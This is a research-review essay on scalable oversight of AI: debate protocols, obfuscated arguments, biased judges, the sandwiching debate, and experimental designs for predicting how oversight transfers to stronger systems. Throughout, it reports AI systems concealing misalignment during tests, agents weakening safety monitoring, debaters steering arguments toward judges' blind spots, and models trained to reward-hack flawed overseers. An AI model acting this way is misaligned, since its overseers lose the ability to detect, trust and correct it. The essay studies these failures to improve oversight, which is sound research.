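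Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can help a judge check a claim that the judge couldn't check alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when the true number is 78,498, and the judge has no time to count them. Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is false. Bob, her opponent, points to a false one, and Alice must then split that half in the same way. They repeat this until they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. This takes 20 steps for a range of one million, and doubling the range adds only one more.

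The judge has done only some addition and one test, but Alice could not have got away with a lie anywhere in the count. The judge can rely on one line of argument out of an enormous number because a skilled opponent chose the weakest point. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge with whom perfectly played debate gives the right answer.

Irving and colleagues infer that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' own ability limits what debate can do. If people are above that level, the capability gap between judge and debaters hardly matters, and we could learn a great deal about superhuman systems from experiments with present ones. Whether people are above it is an empirical question, and the researchers describe their comparison with computer science as only an analogy.

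Human judges may reject a true statement because it contradicts what they already believe, or they may be unable to follow the debate. In a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters could narrow their disagreement to one inference, and a judge might be able to check its logic without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical. Some reasoning also doesn't split neatly into steps, such as when a conclusion depends on weighing many pieces of weak evidence together.

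Their only experiment avoided these problems. Two agents revealed pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels. The pixels were genuine, like the quotations in the later debates about short stories. Irving and colleagues state that debate works only if the evidence revealed to the judge cannot be a lie.

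The original proposal also differs from most later experiments in letting both debaters choose their answers. They may choose the same one, and the hope is that training will lead both to tell the truth. Experiments that assign one debater the wrong answer test whether a judge can spot a lie, but not whether training would have made the debaters honest. Irving and colleagues worried that training might not do this reliably. Two debaters could both become honest, forget how to expose lies because they never encounter any, and then be unable to respond when one of them starts lying again.

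### Errors that neither debater can find

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the debater with the correct answer can expect the higher reward even with limited computing time. This brings the theory closer to real models, but a dishonest debater may still be able to hide an error in an argument too large for anyone to search.

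In 2020, Barnes gave another example involving prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and, for each range, claims that it contains no factor. Ninety-nine of these claims are true. Bob can quickly test the number and show that it is not prime, but to win the debate he must say which range contains the factor, and finding factors is far harder than testing for primes. If Bob guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and Alice will win.

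This is called an obfuscated argument. Alice may not know where the error is either, so even a confession would not help the judge find it. In this example the judge could run the quick test and ignore the argument, but many questions have no such test. On those questions, the judge could not distinguish a long argument with a flaw the opponent cannot find from a correct argument of the same length.

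The debates about short stories could hardly have revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments. Debaters could search all of a 5,000-word story, and when they missed important evidence, a more skilful debater might have found it. Greater skill is less certain to help against obfuscated arguments, because even if a stronger opponent can search more of the argument, a stronger liar can make it larger.

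*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. Alice, the prover, still divides the problem into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. In the example, Bob could answer 99% for every range. To win, Alice must show that one of these estimates is too high or too low. If neither of them can tell the false claim from the true ones, Alice gains nothing on average by trying.

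Bob can reject the conclusion on the basis of small doubts, because it requires all 100 claims to be true. If errors in the claims were independent, a 1% doubt about each would leave a 37% chance that they all hold. Alice may hide the error again when the debate moves on to one of the parts. In an idealised version of the protocol, this shifts Bob's estimate by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts. With 100 parts, that is at most 0.01 percentage points per part, or one point in total.

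The guarantee holds only if Bob has computing power comparable to Alice's and the honest side has a stable argument. Roughly, an argument is stable if its conclusion does not change when the estimates for its parts are slightly wrong. The argument about factors is unstable because one false claim in a hundred overturns it. An argument that a million lines of code are safe could have the same weakness, because a single bad line may make the program dangerous. It is unclear how many of the questions people would want to ask a superhuman system have stable arguments.

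### Judges with systematic errors

Even the best protocol depends on a judge who gets the small steps right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a 2026 paper on how rhetoric affects human judges, points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises the flaw. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, is particularly concerned about systematic errors. Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots.

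A judge who is wrong about 1% of simple questions could decide more than 1% of debates wrongly, because the debaters influence which question a debate ends on. A debater who knows the judge's weaknesses can look for a line of argument that ends on a question the judge is likely to get wrong. The more lines of argument a debater can explore, the more likely it is to find one, so the same judge could become less reliable as the debaters improve.

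Most human experiments measure something closer to the 99%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average cases, because they assigned the statements their debaters defended. An adversary could choose the claims that people judge least accurately. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems yet fail in ways that people don't expect. Judges who have learned where human experts often go wrong may therefore look for errors in the wrong places.

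Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, which works well when the judges make different mistakes. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 73% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each judge right only 40% of the time on a particular question, the majority is right about 27% of the time. Voudouris likewise concludes that juries can correct unrelated errors but may amplify a shared one. A superhuman debater would have good reason to exploit the errors judges share.

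Another approach is to design a protocol that tolerates the judge's errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a variant of debate which assumes that people are wrong about at most a certain share of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which. One debater, Alice, tries to establish a statement, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may also tamper with some of the human answers the argument depends on. An argument that survives this tampering should also survive real mistakes, as long as people make no more of them than Bob could introduce.

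Experiments can help here, because researchers can measure how often people are wrong. However, the error rate applies only to the set of questions on which it was measured. If researchers measure it on exam questions, people may still do much worse on the questions that a superhuman system's arguments lead to.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Before relying on debate, the developer would have to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest while in use, and that the company can tolerate some errors. Sandwiching mainly provides evidence on whether good debating leads to honesty. It provides little evidence on whether a system stays honest after months of further training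 and unfamiliar work.

### The dispute over Cotra's proposal

Researchers were already arguing about whether sandwiching could lead to a general solution when Cotra published the proposal in 2021. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the sandwiching problem was the most promising part of the proposal, but estimated an 80% chance that nobody could solve it across domains without major conceptual progress. Wentworth expected projects that relied on human feedback to produce results that looked impressive but weren't actually good, because such training rewards looking good.

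Wentworth compared the problem to writing a contract. A business owner who doesn't know the law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the firm wants usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also a legal expert. People have had this problem for centuries, and Wentworth did not think they had found a good solution.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the owner could do as well as an expert after studying the law for a year. A year of study costs too much in ordinary business, but many AI assistants might do equivalent work by dividing it into small questions. Cotra gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. One assistant could check a neighbourhood's safety, another its prices and another its walkability, and others could combine the reports. This works only if the problem divides into manageable questions whose answers can be combined reliably.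 The prime-counting debate relies on a similar division, and obfuscated arguments are one way it can fail.

Cotra thought Wentworth might be right about the difficulty, but replied that few people had worked on the problem and nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard. She added that attempts to solve it might also produce the conceptual progress Wentworth considered necessary. Wentworth agreed that even failed attempts could be useful in this way, so they disagreed mostly about how likely the attempts were to succeed. None of the experiments described earlier has produced a general solution. This is consistent with Wentworth's forecast, but the lack of one after five years of modest effort is weak evidence that a solution needs new concepts.

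Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected more directly to Cotra's expectation that methods would keep working above expert level. He argued that a method might succeed in an experiment because the system could not yet model human psychology in detail, because training had applied little pressure, or because the test conditions matched the training conditions. He wanted researchers to list every condition their result might depend on, rather than assume that a more capable system would still meet it.

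Later work supports this advice. Kenton and colleagues had to impose a word limit on their critics, and Anthropic's weak-to-strong method did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers could find these failures because they had correct answers to check against. They cannot yet check what happens when a system understands its overseers much better than the overseers understand it.

Yudkowsky also thought that Cotra's proposal put too much emphasis on controlling models from the outside. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it, and Yudkowsky had more hope for research into both questions. Cotra was interested in such research but doubted that existing tools would still help when a model used concepts that people did not have. Yudkowsky still saw some value in sandwiching, because researchers could try to build a system that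 did not fool gullible people, then ask less gullible people to check whether the researchers had succeeded.

Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, feared that researchers would spend most of their time on engineering for particular tasks, because getting good medical advice out of a model takes a lot of work that has nothing to do with alignment. Hubinger would have preferred to study directly how to make models reveal everything they know. Cotra answered that researchers who set out to make models honest might concentrate on lies that people can already detect. Hubinger had not considered this and became more favourable to the proposal, but still expected a lot of wasted engineering.

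This objection also matters for transfer, because a protocol that succeeds because researchers carefully adapted it to medicine may not even work in law. Most protocols tested so far have not met Cotra's own condition that similar tools should work in several domains.

### Small deceptions before dangerous ones

The most serious objection to the proposal was that projects on health advice or translation seemed unlikely to prepare anyone for systems that deliberately deceive their developers. In what researchers call a treacherous turn, such a system behaves well during training because it detects that it is being trained, then pursues other aims once it is free to do so.

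Cotra accepted that this was a weakness, but expected small-scale deception to appear before the dangerous kind. Researchers experienced in aligning capable models could look for it where it was most likely to occur and study it while systems were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Cotra also pointed out that most other research did not deal with treacherous turns either, and that much of the risk came from more ordinary failures.

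Cotra's expectation about the order looks right so far. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cites studies in which AI systems recognised safety tests and sometimes concealed their misalignment. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Researchers can now study real cases, none of which has caused a catastrophe.

But people can only study the deceptions they detect. If systems become better at concealment, the number of known cases could fall while the problem gets worse. Yudkowsky made a similar point about tools for reading a model's internal reasoning, which might give useful warnings until a model could hide its thoughts from them. Hubinger thought developers had already lost if a model was actively trying to trick such tools. He hoped instead to use them early in training to prevent deceptive models from developing.

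Predictions from test results are unreliable if the system behaves differently under test, and more testing cannot fix this. Suppose a system misleads people in 5% of real cases but never when it suspects a test. Experts who check 1,000 of its test answers will find no deception, and checking 10,000 will only make them more confident that the rate is zero. Training away the deceptions that experts do find may also make matters worse if it removes the obvious cases and leaves better-hidden ones.

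Sandwiching is particularly vulnerable to systems that behave well only when tested, because experts must be able to check the answers. A system might learn that questions with known answers usually come from tests, while questions that nobody can answer usually come from real users. It could then use this difference to decide when to behave well. Yudkowsky saw this danger in 2021 and considered sandwiching informative only if the system did not expect less gullible people to check its work later.

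### Mathematics without a judge

In 2026, AI systems have proved mathematical results that the best human experts had been unable to prove. Researchers developed scalable oversight for situations that look like this one, but people often do not have to judge the proofs. A program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language.

Mathematics with a proof checker therefore resembles Go, which Cotra excluded because the rules determine who has won. A checker gives a model a reliable signal at any level of ability. An obfuscated argument cannot get past it, because it examines every step instead of the few that two debaters choose. The checker's success is encouraging for tasks that people can specify formally, but it is not evidence that a person can supervise a superhuman system by judging its arguments.

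People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, that its definitions are right and that the proof doesn't rely on an unwanted extra assumption. They also have to trust the checking program. Two proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, show why the exact statement matters. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a computer-checked proof that these equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Mathematicians also wanted to know whether this can happen without an outside force, and a further AI-assisted proof showed in November that it can. A checker can confirm either proof, but somebody has to notice which question the proof answers.

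Experts can usually understand a mathematical statement even when they could not have found its proof. Many other tasks lack this separation between understanding a claim and proving it. A formal proof might show that a program never crashes, but the user may want the program to be fair, useful or hard to misuse, and nobody knows how to specify those requirements completely. Deciding whether a specification captures what people want is itself a fuzzy task that requires human judgement.

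Researchers can now use proof checkers to get correct verdicts on work that experts cannot reliably judge by hand. The checkers cover only one kind of task, but that kind now includes work beyond expert level.

### What experts can still check

Outside such fields, human experts can still handle many tasks. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff graded the work by hand, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

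Epoch's results show that experts can still provide reference verdicts on the research work of frontier models, although Epoch did not test an oversight protocol. Researchers could ask less experienced people to supervise the same kind of work and compare their verdicts with those of Epoch's staff. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about using them as judges.

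Experts may stop checking AI work long before they become unable to understand it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of work will overwhelm human reviewers first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. One OpenAI researcher wrote that they barely look at raw code any more, and another that they have little choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first produced. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen.

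Sandwiching results should transfer better to work that experts can judge piece by piece, but not in full, than to work that nobody can understand. If experts find no errors in a random sample of 300 pieces, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the pieces contain errors they can recognise. They can also compare their verdicts with those of a cheaper overseer and keep doing so while the system is in use.

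A sample of this size can easily miss a very rare, catastrophic error. It also can't expose errors that the experts overlook, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect many such errors. Training tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and AI mistakes may not resemble human ones. Even if each result is correct, the overall conclusion about safety could be overconfident.

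Relying on AI may also weaken experts' skills. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and became worse at reading and debugging code, without working much faster on average. If experienced engineers lose skills in the same way, the level at which experts can provide a reference may fall while AI systems continue to improve, which would widen the capability gap further.

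Bodkin and colleagues propose regular comprehension audits. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not explain its design and behaviour, work that depended on it would stop until they could. The audits might preserve the expertise that sandwiching uses as its reference, though they would not show that the work is safe. They would also warn researchers early if people began approving work they did not understand.

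### Use at frontier laboratories

Records of oversight protocols used in production would help researchers test whether experimental results transfer. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Anthropic's trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and the debate training by Kenton and colleagues were research tests. The finding covers only published evidence, and some laboratories may use such protocols without disclosing it, since they keep many details of their training secret.

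The finding also depends on what counts as a protocol. Developers already let AI systems review each other's work, as the remark by the OpenAI researcher suggests, and Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's guardrails for automated software development include automatic reviews. These practices resemble a debate with a critic but no human judge. Laboratories seem to have adopted them mainly because people cannot read everything, and their use does not show that the reviews catch the errors that matter. To find out, a laboratory would have to compare the reviews with careful expert checks and publish both the failures and the successes.

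## Experimental designs that would support predictions

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they apply a trial's results to people unlike its participants. They have worked out the assumptions this requires, and an oversight experiment would have to test the corresponding ones.

### Carrying a result to a new population

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call a result transportable if researchers can calculate an effect in a new population from an experiment in the old one, together with observations of the new one. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give this formula:

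P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The asterisk marks New York. The outcome is *y*, the treatment is *x*, and *z* is a person's age. "Do" means that the researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it. P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of the outcome among people of a given age who received the treatment in Los Angeles, and P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers of that age. Σ_z means multiplying the two for each age and adding up the results.

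In an oversight experiment, *x* could be the protocol, *y* a correct verdict, and *z* the capability gap. In this invented example, judges face gaps of two sizes in the experiment, and the developer plans two uses with a different mix:

| Capability gap | Correct verdicts in the experiment | Share of experiment | Share of planned use A | Share of planned use B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
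| Large | 70% | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Larger than any tested | Unknown | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| **All tasks** | | **80%** | **74%** | **30% to 90%** |

For use A, the formula lowers the estimate from 80% to 74% because more of the tasks have a large gap. For use B, it gives no estimate because 60% of the tasks have a gap that nobody has tested. The tested gaps contribute 30 percentage points, and the untested gaps could add anything from 0 to 60.

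Even the 74% depends on the assumption that judges do equally well in both settings when the gap is the same. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this assumption can fail when *z* is only a stand-in for the real cause. Suppose the researchers had recorded people's language skills instead of their age. New Yorkers might be much older than people in Los Angeles with the same language skills, and so respond differently to the treatment. Similarly, if judges fail because a system is persuasive, two systems with equal benchmark scores may differ greatly in how hard they are to oversee.

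The formula also has to change when the treatment affects *z*, for example when *z* is a biological marker that the drug alters. The weights must then describe the new population under treatment. In oversight, training under a protocol can change how often a system tries to mislead its judge. If it does, weights estimated by observing the new system before that training would be wrong.

Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by drawing a diagram of causes and marking every mechanism that may differ between the populations. Researchers who use the diagram assume that the unmarked mechanisms are the same in both. If they mark every mechanism, they can't conclude anything about the target from the experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers like to list threats to their conclusions in public but keep their assumptions private, because explicit assumptions attract criticism.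 A sandwiching paper with such a diagram would be easier to criticize, and its critics would know which assumption to test next.

### Outside the observed range

Use B violates a condition statisticians call positivity, which requires that every relevant kind of case in the target have some chance of appearing in the study. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) discusses HIV trials that admit only patients whose count of certain immune cells is below a limit. Even if researchers knew exactly how the treatment's effect varied with the count below the limit, many curves would fit those data and still differ above it.

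If experts have checked every case in the experiment, a superhuman system is by definition outside the observed range. Giving more weight to the hardest cases does not help, because experts could check those too. More participants would narrow the uncertainty about the 90% and the 70% in the table, but would not help estimate the unknown figure.

*Transportability without positivity* (2023), by the same team, describes two common responses. Researchers can restrict their claim to the population they studied, which for oversight means making no prediction about superhuman systems. Or they can leave the variable with unobserved values out of the analysis, which for oversight assumes that the capability gap doesn't matter. The team prefers to fill the unobserved region with a simulation based on outside knowledge, such as how a drug works in the body. For oversight, that knowledge might come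 from debate theory or from curves fitted across model sizes. Zivich and colleagues require the range of simulated possibilities to include the truth, which data from the observed region cannot confirm.

No experimental design removes this requirement altogether, but some can reduce how much researchers have to assume, or let them make assumptions about something they understand better.

### Varying the gap and the ability separately

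To separate the effect of the ability gap from the effect of overall ability, researchers need to vary both the overseers and the systems, as Wang did with small models. The most informative comparison raises both abilities by the same amount, which should leave the results unchanged if only the gap matters.

The effect of the ability gap between two models may depend on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) examined how well one model can detect another's errors. On trivia questions, checkers did better when their lead in ability was larger, but on the MMLU exam questions the gap had no clear effect, and models of the same size from different families made the best pairs. Researchers would therefore have to vary model family as well as ability, and repeat the test on several kinds of task.

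Experiments also have to prevent overseers from using the system's identity as a clue. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI supervisors watched other AI agents work and could interrupt them. All the failed runs came from three weaker agents, while 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger one. A supervisor could have scored well by recognising the weaker agents' style and stopping them. The supervisors evidently did not do this, since they raised false alarms more often in the stronger agent's successful runs (18%) than in the weaker agents' (8%). Using equal numbers of successes and failures from each agent would prevent the problem, but weak agents succeed so rarely that collecting enough successes would take many runs.

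A crossed design can show how results change within the tested range and which measure of ability to use when extrapolating, but not whether the pattern continues beyond the strongest system tested.

### Forecasts before each new generation

Researchers can test their extrapolations by publishing a forecast before a new model is released and then scoring the forecast against the results. This prevents them from choosing a measure of ability afterwards because it fits the results. It also gives them practice at the kind of prediction they would have to make about a superhuman system.

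*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) applied this procedure to the simpler question of when a language model will acquire a particular ability during training. The researchers found an early warning sign in one family of models, fixed their rules, and applied them to two families they had never examined. All three registered predictions came true in both families. The sign appeared before the ability each time, but the delay varied a lot. In one family, the sign appeared after 8 billion tokens of training and the ability after 12 billion. In the other, the sign appeared after 1 billion and the ability after 21 billion. The study also reports an earlier forecast that failed.

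Predicting the order of events, or which option will do better, may be easier than predicting exact figures. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted benchmark scores from written descriptions of the tests and was off by almost 15 points on average. Predictions of which of two closely matched tests would produce the higher score were more reliable. Forecasts about oversight might likewise be more reliable on whether debate will beat consultancy than on how accurate the judges will be.

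*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six methods of predicting AI agents' benchmark scores. The best one first predicted a general measure of ability from the release date, then predicted the benchmark score from that measure. Oversight researchers could use the same two steps to predict how well oversight will work. If a forecast was wrong, they could then tell whether they had misjudged the new model's ability or how ability affects oversight.

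A correct forecast is impressive only if it beats a simple rule, such as expecting the same result as last time. If a protocol's accuracy has changed by only one or two points between generations, nearly anyone could predict the next result. The best tests of a theory are its predictions of change, for example that a protocol will stop helping once the system can write arguments too long for its critic to search.

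Researchers also need to check that their criterion for success can be both met and failed. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) reports a registered check that was impossible to pass under its design, because results varied more between repeated runs than the check allowed. A conclusive comparison would have needed 17 runs instead of three. It would be just as easy, and more tempting, to set a criterion so loose that no result could count as a failure. Running the planned analysis on simulated data, once with a protocol that works and once with one that doesn't, should reveal either mistake.

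Registered forecasts still need tasks with known answers, and they say little about a sudden change that no earlier generation gave any sign of.

### Withholding a known discovery

Researchers could try to recreate a situation in which no expert knew the answer. They would train a model on material that omits an important discovery, then ask people who also don't know about it to supervise the model's attempt to make it. Present-day experts would judge whether the overseers accepted the right theory. This design would address one of the weaknesses Burns and colleagues saw in their own experiments, which is that a model may already have read human answers to the test questions.

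The obvious approach is to train a model only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts from before 1931. Some later information got past the filtering, and the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. It is also currently far too weak for this purpose. When given examples of computer programs, which did not exist in its sources, it could write only very simple programs or make small changes to the examples.

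Such leaks are harder to find in a weak model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for them by asking about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak, but wrong answers are evidence against one only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, since a model that remembers nothing would also answer wrongly.

Another approach is to make a capable modern model forget a known result. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes removing the result along with everything that would reveal it, including paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of facts that imply it. Researchers would then check for remaining traces, give the model only basic axioms and tools, and use a proof checker or hidden tests to determine whether it had derived the result again.

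Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, using 20 well-known algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They trained each model to stop revealing an algorithm, then gave it a programming problem that required an equally fast algorithm. Without hints, the three models together recovered only 11 of the 20. Even without this training, preventing models from writing an algorithm's name reduced their success by 19% to 39%, which suggests that they normally rely heavily on recall. Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have removed the knowledge completely.

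One model's average success rate rose from 30% without hints to 73% with a step-by-step explanation. An overseer who knew the discovery could give hints unintentionally, just by asking the right question. Overseers therefore have to be as ignorant of the discovery as the model, which rules out famous discoveries for most human participants. Models trained on the same old texts could serve as overseers instead, though they may not represent people well.

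Disguising a famous discovery may not be enough either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a language model to choose between rival explanations from the history of science, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's older theory of the ether. Across five cases, two of them invented, the model chose correctly 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% when it saw disguised ones, no better than guessing. But it still got the disguised relativity case right every time, because the algebra was recognisable without the real names.

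The study's use of rival explanations is worth copying. If a study included only discoveries that turned out to be true, an overseer who approved every bold theory would get a perfect score. Overseers should also see attractive theories that failed. One case in the study concerns quasicrystals, materials with an unusual ordered structure. The celebrated chemist Linus Pauling wrongly rejected them in favour of a conventional explanation.

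Researchers can avoid leaks altogether by making up the laws to be discovered. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws, which a system would have to work out by experiment. The researchers know the laws because they wrote them, and neither the system nor its overseers can have read about them. However, an invented world is simpler than the real one, and its laws are limited to those a person could think of and understand.

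Tests based on historical discoveries are also limited to ideas that humans can understand. Experts now understand relativity, even though nobody did in 1900. A successful test would show that non-experts can supervise work that was new to everyone at the time, which would be a much stronger result than success on exam questions, but not that they can supervise ideas no human could ever follow.

### Answers that arrive later

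Researchers don't need to withhold the answer to a question if nobody knows it yet. Overseers could judge a system's prediction about a chemistry experiment or a drug trial, and researchers could score those judgments when the results come in. The results will be a sound reference even if the system is better than any expert at such predictions.

Researchers should record whether the overseers were right and how confident they were. *SciPredict*, a benchmark for predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments, found that leading AI models were about as accurate as human experts but poor at recognising which of their predictions were reliable. An overseer who trusted the models' confidence would not know which predictions to check.

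Waiting for results can take years, as in a drug trial, and by then the system under test will be obsolete. The outcome also shows only whether the conclusion was right, so a system that guessed correctly or gave dishonest reasons for a correct conclusion would still receive a perfect score. Waiting is not an option when the question is whether a system will cause a catastrophe.

Researchers could get an answer sooner from formal mathematics. They could hide a proof checker's verdict from overseers, show them an ordinary written proof and a debate about it, and ask whether the statement is true. If the best mathematicians could not have proved the theorems themselves, this would be a sandwiching experiment above expert level, with the checker in place of the experts. A program's failure to verify an argument doesn't prove the statement false, so for false examples researchers should use statements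 whose negation has a checked proof.

Researchers can also run this design on the system they intend to deploy, so they don't have to assume that a result with one system will hold for a more capable one. They do have to assume that a protocol that works in mathematics, or on short-term predictions, will also work on the tasks they care about. That assumption may be easier to justify if the tasks are alike and the protocol works in several checkable fields, but it fails if the system can tell checkable tasks from the others and behaves differently on them.

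### Training a system to exploit a known flaw

Most researchers hope to catch reward hacking if it occurs in their experiments. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately encourages it. The researchers built overseers with specific flaws, such as failing to check part of the answer, and trained a model on a simple version of the word game Codenames. Besides the overseer's score, the model earned a bonus that grew with the difference between that score and the one a flawless overseer would have given. The researchers could then increase the bonus until the model started to cheat.

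With the simplest protocol, a moderate bonus reduced the model's true score by about 0.65 words per game, while the flawed overseer's score fell by only 0.05, so the overseer would hardly have noticed. When the model also had to list the words it was aiming at, it took a worse flaw and a bigger bonus to produce a visible effect. Experiments like this test how much pressure a protocol can withstand, which matters because two protocols that both look safe in normal use may fail at very different levels of pressure.

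The design addresses the worry that present systems behave well only because they haven't yet learned to exploit their overseers. The researchers also argue that anyone who expects a result to carry over should explain how the protocol makes up for the overseer's weakness and why it would also do so in the real task. This was easy to explain in their game because each protocol either covered a given flaw completely or did nothing about it. None of the protocols they tested corrected an overseer's bias.

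In a related approach, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) builds detectable opportunities for cheating into the tasks, so that researchers don't have to search the record of the agent's actions afterwards and decide what counts as a hack.

Both methods can only test flaws that the researchers thought of. A superhuman system might find an unknown one, and a small model may not be capable enough to exploit even a known one. A protocol's failure under this kind of training is therefore good evidence against it, but success shows only that it works against that flaw and that model.

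### Keeping experts out of the protocol

Sandwiching already forbids experts to help the overseers, and experts should stay out of protocol design for the same reason. A doctor who helped to design a protocol for health advice might add an instruction to ask about other medicines, because doctors know that dangerous interactions are common. Overseers who followed the instruction would catch more errors without knowing any medicine, and the experiment would appear to show that laypeople can supervise a medical model. But they would have relied on the doctor's knowledge, and nobody would know which question to add for a superhuman system.

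Expertise can also enter through feedback, when researchers revise a protocol after the experts have scored it. Repeated revision also makes the best score too high by chance. Suppose researchers test 20 versions of a protocol on 100 questions each, and every version is really 70% accurate. Chance will typically move each score by four or five points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average, but it would score about 70% on new questions.

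New questions solve only part of the problem if the same experts score them. Suppose one group of doctors distrusts a treatment that others recommend. A protocol tuned on that group's verdicts may learn to reject the treatment, and it will still do well on new questions that the same doctors mark. Researchers should therefore run the final test only once, with different experts and in a different field. The risk of overfitting grows when AI agents revise the protocol, since they can try hundreds of versions. Anthropic now considers the main bottleneck in alignment research to be designing tests that such agents can optimise without overfitting.

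### A study in detail

Several of these designs can be combined in one study. Suppose a software company wants to know whether a critic model will still help its human reviewers after the next generation of AI is released.

Half the reviewers are programmers with about a year's experience and half are professionals, and none of them know the kind of software under review. The company uses three existing generations of a model. In one protocol, the model explains its program to the reviewer, and in the other, a second copy of the model also criticises the program. This gives 12 combinations of reviewer, model and protocol, with 40 people in each, or 480 in all. Each person reviews eight programs, half of them faulty, without knowing how many are faulty. Half the programs are first attempts. Each of the others is the one an AI judge rated highest out of 64 attempts, which imitates some of the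 pressure of training.

Outside specialists set the reference standard by writing hidden tests and describing every fault, but they take no part in designing the protocols. In the first stage, researchers may revise the protocols. In the second stage, a new panel of specialists assesses a different kind of software, and nobody may revise anything.

To measure ability before the study, the researchers have all the reviewers and models look for faults in a separate set of programs without help. Suppose the less experienced reviewers find 30% of the faults, the professionals 50%, and two of the models 50% and 70%. The researchers can then pair the less experienced reviewers with the 50% model and the professionals with the 70% model, and compare the same 20-point gap at two levels of ability.

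Two additional groups serve as controls. One receives the specialists' own description of each fault. If these reviewers do no better than people without a critic, the experiment cannot measure the benefit of even perfect help. The other group receives critiques written for a different program. If these help as much as critiques of the right program, the benefit comes from making people suspicious.

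**Measurements.** The main measure is how often reviewers accept a faulty program. The researchers also record how often reviewers reject a correct program, and whether they can identify the fault in a faulty one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) argues that most oversight studies neglect whether judges can identify the fault, although a judge who rejects bad work for the wrong reason may not keep rejecting it on harder problems. The paper provides faulty solutions in fields from medicine to mathematics, with experts' descriptions of the faults.

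*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who supervise programming agents, separates three things that the company should also measure: how careful and confident reviewers say they were, what they did to check the work, and whether they dealt with the fault. Its participants saw programs with an obvious fault, a hidden one or none. If reviewers of newer models remain confident and run as many tests but miss more hidden faults, then neither confidence nor effort is a reliable sign of good oversight.

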